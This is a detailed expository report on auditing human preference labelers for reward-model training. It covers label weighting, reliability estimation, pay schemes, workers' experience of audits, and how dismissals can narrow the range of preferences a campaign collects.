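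The effect of feedback also depends on how managers use it. Partnership on AI's *AI and Job Quality* describes workplaces where managers used it for coaching, and workers could put it in context and adopt the suggestions that made sense. When other managers put it straight into performance ratings, the context was often lost and the ratings became partly arbitrary.

### Why deleting weak labels often doesn't help

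In OpenAI's 2020 project, Stiennon and colleagues found that excluding labelers with poorer agreement didn't help the reward model, and that filtering the data generally made the model less accurate. Low-confidence labels were less useful than confident ones, but including them was still better than leaving them out.

One reason is that even the weakest labelers were fairly good. On the hardest comparisons, they agreed with researchers about as often as researchers agreed with each other. Screening had already kept out the people who would have done worst, so the finding may not apply to a campaign that accepts anyone.

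The other reason is that noisy labels still carry signal. A labeler who guesses on some items weakens the group's preference without reversing it. Suppose a campaign has n careful labels and m labels from someone with care rate η. The signal in the combined data is proportional to n + ηm, while the random noise grows with √(n + m). For working out which responses people prefer, the data are therefore worth as much as

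(n + ηm)² / (n + m)

careful labels. If the campaign can give the doubtful labels a weight of η, the value rises to n + η²m. The table shows the result for 900 careful labels and 100 doubtful ones.

| Care rate of the doubtful labeler | Keep all labels at full weight | Keep them at reduced weight | Delete the doubtful labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 960 | 964 | 900 |
| 0.5 | 903 | 925 | 900 |
| 0.2 | 846 | 904 | 900 |
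| 0 | 810 | 900 | 900 |

Deleting a labeler's past labels helps only if they took care on fewer than about half of the items, which corresponds to less than 75% agreement on gold items that attentive people always get right. Most labelers who narrowly fail an audit will score above that. If the labels are instead given the right weight, even those from a very careless labeler do no harm.

The campaign still has to pay for future labels, and a label from someone with a care rate of 0.7 costs as much as a careful one but is worth about half as much (0.7² = 0.49). Replacing that person can make sense even though deleting their past labels would not, provided the replacement is better and doesn't cost too much to find and train.

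This calculation applies only to labelers who guess at random. A labeler who always picks the longer response biases the reward model toward length, and giving their labels less weight reduces that bias but doesn't remove it.

### When removal pays

In *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) tested how much label noise training can tolerate. They treated a large reward model's preferences between a smaller language model's responses as correct. They then corrupted a chosen share of these labels, trained the smaller model on the resulting set, and counted how often the reward model scored the smaller model's responses higher after training than before.

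When less than 30% of the labels were wrong, ten more points of noise lowered this win rate by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. Training still helped when 45% of the labels were wrong but did harm at 50%. The steeper drop makes sense because flipping a share e of the labels shrinks the signal to 1 − 2e of its original size. Going from 10% to 20% noise cuts the signal by a quarter, and going from 40% to 45% cuts it in half.

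Suppose 90 of 100 labelers are wrong 20% of the time and the other ten always guess. Removing the guessers would lower the overall noise rate from 23% to 20%. In the range that Gao and colleagues tested, that would raise the win rate by less than three points, and the campaign would lose a tenth of its data.

Gao and colleagues also tried keeping only pairs with a clear winner. This helped against errors concentrated on close calls, even when it removed more than half of the pairs, but not against errors that hit all pairs equally. Very strict filtering made results worse. Gao and colleagues measured closeness with the reward model that defined the right answers, which may explain why their finding seems to contradict the 2020 result. A real campaign has no such model, so Stiennon and colleagues had to rely on the labelers' own confidence.

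Removal therefore helps when a labeler's answers are close to random and can't be weighted, or when they are wrong in a consistent direction. It helps more if the rest of the data is already very noisy. But noise estimates for human labels need care, since they often count any disagreement with an expert as an error. By that standard, the researchers in the 2020 project would have been wrong 27% of the time.

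### Weighting labelers by reliability

In 1979, Dawid and Skene published the classic method for estimating labelers' reliability without gold items. It starts with the majority answer for each item. It then scores each labeler against the current answers and re-estimates the answers, giving more weight to labelers with high scores. It repeats these two steps until the estimates stop changing.

Suppose Ana, Ben and their colleague Carla all judge the same 20 comparisons. They all agree on 12. Ben is the only one to disagree on five, Ana on two and Carla on one. Carla therefore agrees with the majority 95% of the time, Ana 90% and Ben 75%.

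On the comparison where Carla stands alone, the majority favors Ana and Ben. To weigh the two sides, the method multiplies the odds that each labeler is right. Ana's odds are 9 to 1, Ben's 3 to 1 and Carla's 19 to 1, so the odds that Ana and Ben are right are

(9 × 3) / 19 = 1.42

or a probability of 59%. Since their answer is no longer certain, the method counts only part of it in their favor when it scores everyone again. Ben's score falls, which makes his vote count for less, which in turn makes Carla look better. The scores settle at 98% for Carla, 86% for Ana and 71% for Ben, and the probability that Carla was right on the disputed comparison is then 79%. One reliable labeler has outvoted two weaker ones.

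The full version gives each labeler a table of error rates, so it can represent someone who calls too many pairs a tie. But it estimates reliability only from agreement. If Ana and Ben share a bad habit, it will give their votes more weight, and an honest labeler with unusual tastes will look unreliable. The same votes would also be consistent with all three usually being wrong. Anyone using the method has to assume that most labelers are usually right, or check with some gold items.

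### Estimating reliability during training

Newer methods estimate reliability while they learn which responses are better. Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, add a number β for each labeler to the usual preference formula:

P(the labeler prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−β(r(A) − r(B)))

A β of 1 describes a careful labeler, 0 a guesser and −1 someone who reverses every preference. On 250,249 judgments of which of two faces was older, weighting labelers by β raised accuracy only from 79.0% to 79.2%. The people who collected that data had already used gold items to remove poor labelers. On a smaller dataset about the difficulty of reading passages, with no record of such removal, accuracy rose from 68.0% to 69.6%. When Shejole and colleagues added simulated spammers to the face data, up to 44% of all labelers, the ordinary method got much worse, while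 the reliability methods held up well. So a campaign that already removes its guessers has little to gain from weighting.

A negative β also lets a campaign recover reversed labels. In simulated robot tasks, the method in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues, 2026) learned a similar trust value for each labeler and reversed the answers of consistently contrary ones. When most labelers were reliable, it identified the correct direction of the preferences in about 99% of cases. This could make months of labels usable from someone who had confused the two ends of the preference scale.

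For language models, *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) applied Dawid and Skene's method to 10,461 comparisons by 227 labelers and gave less weight to comparisons on which reliable labelers disagreed. With one common training method, this raised one model's win rate on a set of difficult requests from 43.7% to 46.6%, but another model's fell from 78.2% to 77.1%. Gains with other training methods were sometimes much larger.

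It isn't clear how much of the improvement comes from spotting poor labelers. The method classified 29% of the comparisons as ties and dropped them, compared with 12% classified as ties by a simple vote, so some of the benefit may come from leaving out close calls. Huang and colleagues saw gains on *HelpSteer2* data too, although those data don't identify the labelers, so they had to use each score's position in the list instead. They also found that the lowest reliability scores belonged mainly to people who had labeled very few comparisons, and nobody should be dismissed based on an estimate from so few labels.

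Most campaigns collect one label per comparison, which leaves no other labelers to compare with. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, use the language model in training as the second opinion. If the model gives a probability p to the response the labeler chose, and the labeler is right with probability a, the chance that the label is correct is

pa / (pa + (1 − p)(1 − a))

Suppose p is 20%. The label is 69% likely to be correct if it comes from someone who is right 90% of the time, and 27% if they are right 60% of the time. Training weights each label by this probability, and moves the estimate of each labeler's reliability towards the average probability for their labels. The method improved win rates by up to seven points. Cao and colleagues prove that it finds the true reliabilities if the model's own probabilities are perfectly accurate, but those of a model in training are far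 from accurate. If a labeler notices errors that the model misses, the method could give their correct labels less weight.

### Old labels after an alarm

When a running tally such as CUSUM sets off an alarm, some bad labels are probably already in the data. They most likely began when the tally last stood at zero. In the earlier example, that was after Ana's first gold item on Thursday, and the alarm came on Monday evening. She produced a little over 200 ordinary labels in between.

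The start date is uncertain, though. Each earlier gold item that Ana got right multiplies the likelihood of an earlier start by 0.75/0.90. A start on Wednesday morning would include five more right answers, so it is 40% as likely as the best estimate. A start on the previous Monday is 9% as likely. A cautious auditor would treat all 456 ordinary labels from the six days as suspect, and would first check some of them in case the alarm was false.

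If Ana's gold score fell from 90% to 75% because she was guessing, her care rate fell to about 0.63. That is above the break-even point, so her labels are worth keeping even at full weight. At reduced weight, the 456 labels are worth about 178 of her normal ones. The campaign can treat Ana as two labelers, one before the change and one after, so that the lower weight applies only to her later labels.

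Relabeling everything would take about 46 hours. For training, it is usually better to spend those hours labeling new comparisons and keep the old labels too. Stiennon and colleagues similarly chose to cover as many comparisons as possible, usually collecting only one label for each, even though taking the majority of three labels raised agreement with researchers from 72% to 77%. Test data are an exception, because wrong labels there can lead a company to choose the wrong model.

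Other causes call for different treatment:

- If a labeler misunderstood a rule, the suspect labels go back to the day the rule took effect, but only the comparisons that the rule decides need relabeling.
- If a labeler followed a rule such as picking the longer response, the campaign should discard or relabel the affected work, since more of it means more bias.
- If a labeler copied an AI, the labels may look accurate. A campaign that wants human preferences still has to drop them, back to the earliest sign of copying.

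All of this requires storing the labeler, the date and the guideline version with every label. The people running the campaign should also record which labels each reward model was trained on, so that they can tell which models need retraining.

### Bonuses and gradual pay

In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu and colleagues ask how close a company can get to the result it would achieve if it could directly observe how careful its labelers are. They compare a single bonus for passing the audit with pay that rises steadily with the audit score.

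A single bonus for passing rewards extra care mainly near the pass mark. Suppose Ana can earn $100 for getting at least 64 of 80 gold items right. Improving from 80% to 85% accuracy raises her expected bonus by more than $30, but improving from 90% to 95% raises it by about 20 cents. If she earned $1 for each percentage point of accuracy instead, either improvement would be worth $5.

Increasing the number of audited items from 100 to 400 cuts the gap between the company's actual and ideal results to about 44% of its former size with a single bonus (at the earlier rate of 1/√(n log n)) and to 25% with gradual pay (at 1/n). Liu and colleagues prove that no other pay scheme can close the gap at a faster rate.

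The quality of the audited items also matters. By their formula, for a labeler with a care rate of 0.9, one of the clear gold items from the earlier examples is about as informative as ten spot checks of ordinary pairs. If pay varied gradually with spot-check results, labelers would also lose a little pay for every honest disagreement with the reviewer.

These results are about rates, so they don't show which scheme is better for a short test. They also assume that labelers know how the scheme works, but many don't even know what the company measures.

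### What labelers know about their audits

For *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, the Alphabet workers' union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity surveyed 160 US data workers between April and July 2025 and interviewed 15 of them. Only 14% found the standards for staying in good standing completely clear, while half found them somewhat unclear and 36% very unclear. One worker said raters had to be 97% accurate, although their instructions didn't cover the range of AI responses they saw every day.

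Thirty-one percent of the workers had been suspended at some point, and 88% of those were not paid while suspended. One former worker on the platform Outlier was locked out for three months and got what looked like an automatic reply from support. A manager eventually restored the account, and the worker concluded that software had raised the flag without anyone checking it. Another former Outlier worker, an expert in business, said a non-expert had marked down their answer. Managers often told people to raise their average by doing more good work instead of properly investigating their appeals.

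The union and its partner recruited people through social media and worker networks, so those with complaints may be overrepresented. Many participants did other kinds of data work, and the survey doesn't show how many suspensions followed a failed quality check. Still, a labeler who doesn't know the standard or the reason for a suspension has little chance of correcting the problem.

Labelers elsewhere can lose even more when they fail an audit. According to ADM+S, an Australian research center, Chinese platforms often pay only after work has met a preset standard, so people can spend hours on tasks and earn nothing. GIZ's *Invisible Workers Visible Harms* (2026), a report from Germany's development agency on data work in Asia and Africa, says confidentiality agreements routinely keep workers from seeking redress.

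### What notice, reasons and appeals would cost

Krista Pawloski, who works on Mechanical Turk, told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that platforms justify their secrecy as protection against scammers. Protection against scammers is a good reason to hide which items are gold, but a much weaker reason to hide the pass mark. In the experiment by Hata and colleagues, people shown a low pass mark were not significantly less accurate than those shown a high one, and fewer of them quit.

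Giving reasons takes more work, because the campaign has to replace every gold item whose answer it reveals. In the earlier example of 100 labelers, about ten fail in a typical week, with close to 60 missed items among them. If each replacement takes half an hour to write and test, replacing all 60 would take 30 hours. Hearing an appeal on every missed item, at six minutes each, would take a reviewer another six hours. The total of 36 hours is less than 1% of the 4,000 hours the group works in a week. The campaign could avoid most of the replacement work by naming the rule the labeler broke and illustrating it with a retired gold item.

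Suspected AI use is harder to handle openly. If a company tells labelers that it caught them by logging pasted text, the next person will type the text instead. But a reviewer can call a labeler and, without revealing what raised the suspicion, ask them to explain a few recent choices.

About four in ten of the failures in that example are false flags, so appeals would save some good labelers. Rechecking the missed items will reveal a wrong answer key, but a labeler who was unlucky needs a fresh set of gold items. Appeals can also improve the audit, since an item that many careful labelers dispute probably shouldn't be gold.

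## Do the audits silently narrow the range of preferences collected?

Audits can narrow the range of preferences collected, and probably do when gold items include matters of taste. No one appears to have published a measurement of this in a working preference campaign, so the evidence comes from worked examples and studies of similar tasks.

Audits can narrow the range of preferences collected if staff dismiss careful labelers whose tastes differ from the answer key. Labelers who stay may learn to give the answers they think the researchers want. Staff who rightly keep disputed comparisons out of the gold items may also drop those comparisons from the training data. Agreement rates rise in all three cases, so a quality report would show the loss of variety as an improvement.

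### How a careful minority disappears

Suppose 100 labelers must each match at least 16 of 20 gold answers every week, and the campaign dismisses anyone who fails once. Eighty of them match the gold answers 90% of the time. The other 20 are equally careful but prefer shorter responses, so they disagree with the gold answers on two more items in 20 and match 80% of the time. Each week, about 4% of the larger group and 37% of the smaller group will fail.

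| Weeks completed | Larger group, average number left | Smaller group, average number left | Smaller group's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 20 | 20% |
| 1 | 76.5 | 12.6 | 14% |
| 2 | 73.2 | 7.9 | 10% |
| 3 | 70.1 | 5.0 | 7% |
| 4 | 67.0 | 3.1 | 4.5% |

The smaller group shrinks from a fifth of the workforce to about 4.5% in four weeks, although nobody in it worked carelessly. These figures are illustrative, and real groups may differ from the key by more or less than two items in 20.

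Replacing everyone the campaign dismisses with people from the original mix doesn't restore the balance, because a labeler from the larger group will last about 23 weeks on average and one from the smaller group less than three. The smaller group's share settles at about 3%.

The training data narrow more slowly than the workforce. Over the four weeks, the smaller group still produces about 13% of the labels. Deleting all past labels from dismissed labelers would also reduce that share to 4.5%.

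A change of this size can have a large effect after training. Suppose the larger group chooses the more detailed of two responses 60% of the time and the smaller group 20%. With the original mix, 52% of labels favor the detailed response. When the smaller group supplies only 4.5% of labels, that share rises to 58%, and the reward gap grows from 0.08 to 0.33. The odds of a detailed response over a short one then rise from about 2:1 to about 27:1 at the theoretical optimum of training, with the same penalty of 0.1 as in the earlier example.

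The next table shows the smaller group's share under other rules. In the last row, both groups match clear gold items 97% of the time.

| Rule for dismissal | Share after 4 weeks | Share after 24 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| One weekly failure | 4.5% | Practically zero |
| Two weekly failures in a row | 15% | 2% |
| Fewer than 64 right out of 80 over four weeks | 12% | 1% |
| One weekly failure, clear gold only | 20% | 20% |

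Requiring several failures before removing a labeler protects against bad luck, but it only delays removal for the smaller group, whose expected score is exactly at the pass mark. Gold items with clear answers solve this problem, provided the answers are also clear to the smaller group. If everyone who chose the items likes long responses, they can all think an answer is clear when it is a matter of taste.

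Some projects rely on this effect. *FACET* (2023), a set of labeled images for testing the fairness of computer vision, tried to keep out people with "a clear bias" by accepting only labelers with high accuracy on a training set. It expected that consistent bias would keep a person's score too low. That may well have worked, but a test like this also keeps out people whose answers differ from the key in consistent but harmless ways.

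### Learning what the researchers want

Labelers who want to keep their jobs have a reason to predict the answer key instead of giving their own opinion. How much this would change their answers depends on how much their preferences differ from the researchers'.

The difference was large in one well-documented case. *DICES Dataset* (2023) describes a task in which people judged whether a chatbot's replies were harmful, biased or otherwise unsafe by answering "yes", "no" or "unsure" to a series of questions. One version, DICES-350, contains 350 conversations in which users tried to provoke the chatbot. The organizers recruited 123 Americans in roughly equal numbers from 12 combinations of age group and ethnicity, and everyone judged every conversation. Trust and safety experts, who typically write such guidelines, supplied the gold labels.

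*All that Agrees Is Not Gold* (Wang, Díaz and colleagues, 2023) compared the experts' labels with the majority label of 104 labelers, after excluding 19 whose work looked unreliable.

| | Experts: safe | Experts: unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Majority of labelers: safe | 46% | 30% |
| Majority of labelers: unsafe | 4% | 20% |

The experts and the labelers disagreed on 34% of conversations, and in most of these the experts were stricter. For example, a user asked why Asian people were "so scrawny", and the chatbot replied that it might not be the best person to ask, then asked why the user wanted to know. The experts called this unsafe, but 70 of the 104 labelers called it safe.

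Suppose a campaign picked 20 of these conversations at random as gold items. Someone who always gave the majority verdict would match about 13 on average and would match at least 16 only about 14% of the time. Labelers could quickly improve their scores by marking more borderline conversations as unsafe, regardless of their own judgment. The same people would still be labeling, so the makeup of the workforce would not reveal the change.

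Hidden gold items limit this kind of learning because labelers don't see the answers, but corrections, debriefings and coaching sessions reveal them. In the search experiment by Le and colleagues described earlier, labelers who saw the right answers seem to have learned which answer was common. Nobody appears to have measured how much preference labelers adapt this way, or whether they apply what they learn to comparisons that are a matter of taste.

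### When disputed comparisons drop out

A comparison that careful people disagree on can't be a gold item, but it can still be useful for training because the reward model can learn from it that people differ. The campaign starts to lose variety when it requires agreement for all its data, not only for gold items.

Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, show why removing disagreements can look attractive. They had 33 graduate students judge 720 pairs of responses from Anthropic's public preference data, with two students per pair. The instructions were general, to leave room for personal interpretation. In about 13% of pairs, the two students preferred opposite responses and at least one of them called the difference large. Leaving out these pairs raised agreement (κ) from 0.43 to 0.72.

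Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that a campaign can get high-quality data by giving up a small share of its pairs. But removing the largest disagreements would raise κ even if every label were a sincere opinion, and the same is true of the similar filter for *HelpSteer2*. The higher κ therefore doesn't show that the remaining labels were chosen more carefully.

The study also gives a reason not to treat disputed pairs as inherently flawed. The same students scored each response separately on another occasion. The items with large disagreements in one format overlapped with those in the other by only 0.25, where 1 is complete overlap. Whether an item counts as disputed evidently depends on how the question is asked. With only two people per item, it also depends on which two are asked and how consistent they are.

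A campaign can keep the disagreement instead. *ProsocialDialog* (2022) had three people judge whether a conversation was casual, needed caution or needed intervention. It then turned their votes into five final labels, including "possibly needs caution" and "probably needs caution", so that splits remained visible. Preference campaigns could similarly record the share of labelers who chose each response.

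### Who fails attention checks?

Most of the evidence on who fails hidden checks comes from surveys. Berinsky, Margolis and Sances (2014) found that respondents who were young, Black, male or less educated were more likely to fail.

Newer studies partly confirm this. In *Perceptions of science, science communication, and climate change attitudes in 68 countries*, Mede, Cologna and colleagues (2025) used two attention checks. Of the people who reached each check, 4% failed the first and 24% the second. On the second, the odds of failure were about 1.6 times as high for people 15 years younger. Men and people without a college education also failed somewhat more often. Failures were common in Brazil, India and Türkiye and much rarer in Romania, Uruguay and the United Kingdom.

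Mede and colleagues see these differences as evidence that the checks worked, since earlier research had found the same demographic groups to be less attentive. They then weighted the remaining answers by age, gender and education to match each country's population. A preference campaign could do the same, but weighting uses the answers of young people who passed to represent those who failed, so it can't restore an opinion held only by those who failed.

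Among 407 students in *Data Quality and Study Compliance Among College Students Across 2 Recruitment Sources*, 55 failed at least one check. Black students failed more often than others, but gender and age made no clear difference.

Failing checks can also correlate with personality. *Standard experimental paradigm designs and data exclusion practices in cognitive psychology* (2023) compared 919 people who met all of a study's requirements with 33 who needed many attempts to pass its simple checks. The two groups differed on eight of ten questionnaires, including those on anxiety, impulsivity and self-control. Careless answers to the questionnaires may explain some of that difference.

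Careful people can also fail attention checks. YouGov found that people were about seven percentage points more likely to pass a check when it had no line break, possibly because the line break kept respondents with small screens from seeing the whole question at once. About 61% of the respondents used a mobile device, and phone users tend to be younger, poorer or less educated. A badly formatted check could therefore exclude some groups more than others even if everyone tried equally hard.

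The demographic figures need some caution, because some people who fail checks may only claim to be young. Pew Research Center reports that people who rush through paid surveys without answering truthfully disproportionately claim to be young or Hispanic, possibly because researchers look for participants from these groups.

These studies show that checks exclude people unevenly, but the checks mostly tested whether people were reading. We can therefore learn little from these studies about how many labelers would fail because of their taste in responses.

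### Do groups disagree with the answer key?

One conversation in the DICES data began with a user saying "let's look for the lynching tree", and the chatbot cheerfully agreed. The experts called the conversation unsafe, as did 71% of Black labelers, 70% of Latino labelers, 59% of Asian labelers and 44% of White labelers. If this were a gold item with the experts' label as the answer, White labelers would fail it most often.

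Over all 350 conversations, the groups differed little in how well they agreed with the experts. Agreement ranged from 0.16 for White labelers to 0.22 for Latino labelers, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement. When Wang and colleagues compared the groups with a related measure, nearly all the margins of error overlapped. An audit based on these gold labels would probably have failed people from every group at similar rates. It would still have failed many careful people, because agreement was low in every group.

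Checking demographics can also miss a narrowing of preferences. A liking for short responses, a formal tone or frank advice may be spread across every age and ethnicity. An audit could therefore remove most of the people with one of these tastes and barely change the workforce's demographics.

### What filters remove

Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Quality and Variation*, come closest to comparing removed labelers with those who stay. They needed datasets that still included answers from people the original researchers had flagged as spammers, and found only two suitable ones among 22 candidates. One was DICES-350, where 19 of 123 people were flagged. In the other, 207 Mechanical Turk workers answered 16 questions about their experiences and opinions, and 40 were flagged.

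The researchers ranked the labelers with three methods that use only the labelers' answers. The first was each labeler's average κ with all the others. The second, CrowdTruth, also rewards agreement but gives less weight to items that divide labelers. The third, MACE, resembles Dawid and Skene's method and estimates how often each labeler gives the true answer instead of spamming. The researchers then removed more and more of the lowest-ranked labelers.

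On the Mechanical Turk survey, no method classified people more accurately, at any cutoff, than removing nobody. Removing a genuine person lowers accuracy by as much as removing a spammer raises it, so at every cutoff the methods must have removed at least as many genuine people as spammers.

On DICES-350, average κ and MACE did better than removing nobody only when they removed less than a tenth of the group. They worked best when they removed up to about 4%, or five people, although 19 had been flagged. Fleisig and colleagues recommend removing less than 5%. As more people were removed, every method eventually moved the average label away from the average among genuine labelers. Most methods also reduced the variety of answers, and CrowdTruth reduced it most.

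The methods worked poorly because most of the flagged labelers answered much like everyone else. Those who stood out tended to give the same answer repeatedly, which can produce fairly good agreement with other labelers. In the DICES data, 61% of the labelers' judgments were "safe", so someone who clicked "safe" every time would agree with a typical colleague about 61% of the time. A careful labeler with unusual opinions could easily agree less often.

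The study is a limited guide to preference audits because nobody could be certain that the flagged people were spammers, and the researchers tested filters based on agreement, not gold items. They suggest using test questions with unambiguous answers as additional evidence. Their results are therefore an argument against dismissing people over shared-pool scores alone, but not against using clear gold items.

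Other research also suggests that filtering can improve a model while narrowing the range of judgments it learns from. *Noise Audits Improve Moral Foundation Classification* (2022) reports that software learned to recognize moral values in text better after the researchers removed judgments that fit poorly with the rest. They warn that this filtering could remove the judgments of particular demographic groups, and suggest discarding a proportionate share from each group instead.

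InstructGPT, a preference project, provides some evidence against narrowing. As described earlier, its entry test didn't make its labelers more uniform than an unscreened group. But that was a single test at the start, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of months of repeated removals.

### The case for uniform answers

In many campaigns, the audit is meant to reduce variety. If a company forbids its model to promote brands, a labeler who sees no harm in a recommendation still has to mark it as a violation. As in the rule-applying tasks described earlier, the company isn't paying for the labeler's opinion. If labelers applied different standards, the model might recommend a brand in one conversation and refuse to in the next.

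The results from DICES-350 support this distinction. Agreement between labelers and experts was lowest, at 0.13, on whether a reply broke company-specific rules, compared with 0.31 for harmful content and 0.40 for political content. Wang and colleagues point out that labelers may not know the background to a company's policies, while experts may miss harms that labelers recognize from experience. Training labelers until they agree on the company's rules fills a gap in knowledge without losing honest preferences, but training them to agree on what feels insulting could lose some.

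Noise can also look like diversity. Suppose 10% of attentive people prefer response B, and 15% of labelers guess. The share of labels for B will be

0.85 × 10% + 0.15 × 50% = 16%

Nearly half of the apparent support for B then comes from labels chosen at random. A company that kept every label to protect minority views would overestimate support for B by more than half. The problem can be worse for small groups. In a 2023 test by Pew Research Center, errors in online surveys were nearly twice as large for young and Hispanic adults as for the whole population, largely because of bogus respondents who claimed to belong to these groups.

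The spammers whom Fleisig and colleagues could identify mostly repeated one answer. If that is the common answer, leaving their labels in understates real disagreement rather than exaggerating it. So keeping every labeler doesn't guarantee that the data accurately reflects what people prefer.

The case for removing labelers also depends on what removal achieves. In OpenAI's 2020 project, excluding labelers with poor agreement didn't help the reward model, so a campaign with reasonably good labelers may gain little from removal while risking a narrower range of preferences. Stricter audits are worth that risk when many labelers guess or when a wrong label could teach a model to give dangerous advice.

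### Low gold scores and steady answers

Repeat items are the simplest way to tell whether someone with a low gold score is guessing. A careful labeler with unusual tastes should disagree with the key but agree with their own earlier answers.

| | High gold score | Low gold score |
|---|---|---|
| High self-consistency | Careful, with tastes close to the key | Unusual taste, a misunderstood rule or a fixed shortcut |
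| Low self-consistency | Careful on clear items, but with weak preferences or less effort on others | Probably guessing |

In the example of the shrinking minority, a careful member of the smaller group matches 80% of the gold answers. Someone with the majority's tastes who guesses on a quarter of the items also scores 80%. By the self-consistency formula given earlier, with δ = 0.1, the careful labeler should repeat 95% of their answers and the guesser about 84%. Telling them apart with a 10% chance of error each way takes about 45 repeats, or four and a half hours of the labeler's time. This is worth the time, since the alternative may be dismissing a good labeler.

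A labeler can get a high repeat score by following a fixed shortcut, such as choosing the shorter response to avoid reading. But a labeler may also sincerely prefer short responses. Gold items in which the longer response is clearly right help distinguish the two, because a careful labeler who prefers brevity will usually still get them right.

Low self-consistency is weaker evidence of carelessness, since many careful people also contradict themselves. Ghafouri and colleagues compared the ratings each person gave to similar prompts in PRISM, a public dataset of people's ratings of chatbot responses, and counted a difference of at least 15 points out of 100 as a conflict. The median person conflicted on more than half of their similar pairs. Rewording a request can change its rating even more. In another dataset, one person gave a request to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls 100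 points for harm and a reworded version zero.

A consistency test probably wouldn't exclude one demographic group much more than another, since Ghafouri and colleagues found that demographic traits, political views and personality explained little or none of the differences in consistency. The test could still shift the data toward higher harm ratings, because the less consistent people it removes tended to rate content as less harmful (the correlation was −0.65). Part of this correlation may come from the scale, since someone who scores almost everything near 100 has little room to contradict themselves.

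### Asking for reasons

A written reason can show whether a labeler noticed what matters in a comparison. If a labeler rejects the gold response because it "takes four paragraphs to answer a yes-or-no question", they have read it and their preference is defensible. If they praise a detail that neither response contains, they probably haven't read the responses. *ProsocialDialog* asked for a one-sentence reason with each judgment, partly because the label alone doesn't show why someone chose it.

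The reviewer shouldn't know the gold answer when judging a labeler's reason, or they may fault a sound explanation simply because it supports the "wrong" response. Mixing in reasons from labelers who matched the key also helps, because the reviewer then can't assume that every reason sent for review comes from a suspected failure.

Reasons take time to write and read, so they suit disputed cases better than routine audits. They also favor people who write well, and an AI can supply them. A sincere labeler may have trouble explaining a preference for one tone over another. A short conversation avoids some of these problems, but it lets the reviewer's sympathy influence the audit.

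### Agreement with similar people

A labeler who disagrees with the gold answers may agree with others who share their background. Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2023) argue that disagreements about safety may follow social and demographic lines, and that gold standards based on majority votes hide them. An auditor who finds such a pattern has a good reason to keep the labeler.

However, the test needs a lot of data. For example, 71% of Black labelers and 44% of White labelers called the lynching conversation unsafe. If the rest called it safe, two Black labelers would agree with each other 59% of the time, and a Black and a White labeler 47% of the time. The gap is small even though this example was chosen because the groups differed. Over a typical set of comparisons, a labeler would agree with their own group barely more often than with everyone else.

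A campaign also has to collect personal information to form the groups, and the right groups may not be demographic. It could instead cluster labelers by their answers. This would find people who prefer short responses, but also people who click on the shorter response without reading, and the auditor would still need clear gold items to tell them apart. Small clusters are a particular problem because a labeler with a rare but sincere view may have nobody to agree with.

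### A group that nobody removes

The most direct way to measure narrowing is to run a campaign with and without removals. The organizers could randomly exempt some labelers from dismissal for low gold scores, while giving them the same instructions, pay and hidden checks as everyone else. After a few months, both groups would judge the same new comparisons. If removals have narrowed the range of tastes, the two groups' preferences should differ.

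In the earlier example, removals raised the share of labels for the detailed response from 52% to 58%. Detecting this difference with a 10% chance of error each way takes about 850 labels from each group if all labels are independent. But answers from the same person tend to be alike. If each labeler judges 40 comparisons and the correlation between answers from the same labeler is 0.05, each group needs about 2,500 labels from about 60 people. A large campaign could collect that many, especially since it could also train on the labels.

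The group without removals will also contain more guessers, whose answers pull every share towards 50%. A difference between the groups could therefore come from noise instead of lost opinions. The researchers can use clear gold and repeat items to estimate the amount of guessing and correct for it. They should also keep the assignment secret from labelers, because those who know they can't lose their jobs may work differently.

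A cheaper version needs no second group. In November 2024, Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 11,114 US adults and then tested how several ways of removing bogus respondents changed its estimates of turnout and vote choice. A campaign can likewise apply its dismissal rule to old data and see which preferences change. This works only if the campaign still has the labels of the people it dismissed, and the test can't show how labelers adapted to the audit. Pew could also match consenting respondents to a voter file, but no comparable record exists of people's true preferences between chatbot responses.

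### Watching disagreement over time

A campaign that can't run an experiment can at least track how often labelers disagree on ordinary shared-pool items. These items should stay similar from month to month, as anchor comparisons do, and should include matters of taste. Gold items won't work for this because the campaign chose them to avoid disagreement.

The usual disagreement rate can miss a large loss of variety. When the share of labels for the detailed response rises from 52% to 58%, the chance that two labelers disagree falls only from 50% to 49%. If the groups have nearly opposite tastes, with 90% of the larger group and 10% of the smaller group preferring the detailed response, the same removals cut that chance from 38% to 23%. Auditors should track which response people choose as well as how often they disagree.

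Comparing the labelers who stayed with those who left can show how the range of preferences narrowed. If the group's preferences changed but the remaining labelers still answer as they did at the start, departures explain the change. If the remaining labelers have moved towards the preferences in the answer key on items that have no right answer, they may be learning what the researchers want. Some labelers leave on their own, so the researchers also have to record why each one left.

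Disagreement can fall without any narrowing of preferences if guidelines become clearer, labelers work more carefully, or the model starts to produce more obvious differences in quality. Shared strain of the kind Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk describe could also push many labelers towards the same answers. The range of preferences might then shrink even if the campaign had dismissed no one, and only a comparison with people who work under different conditions would reveal the cause.
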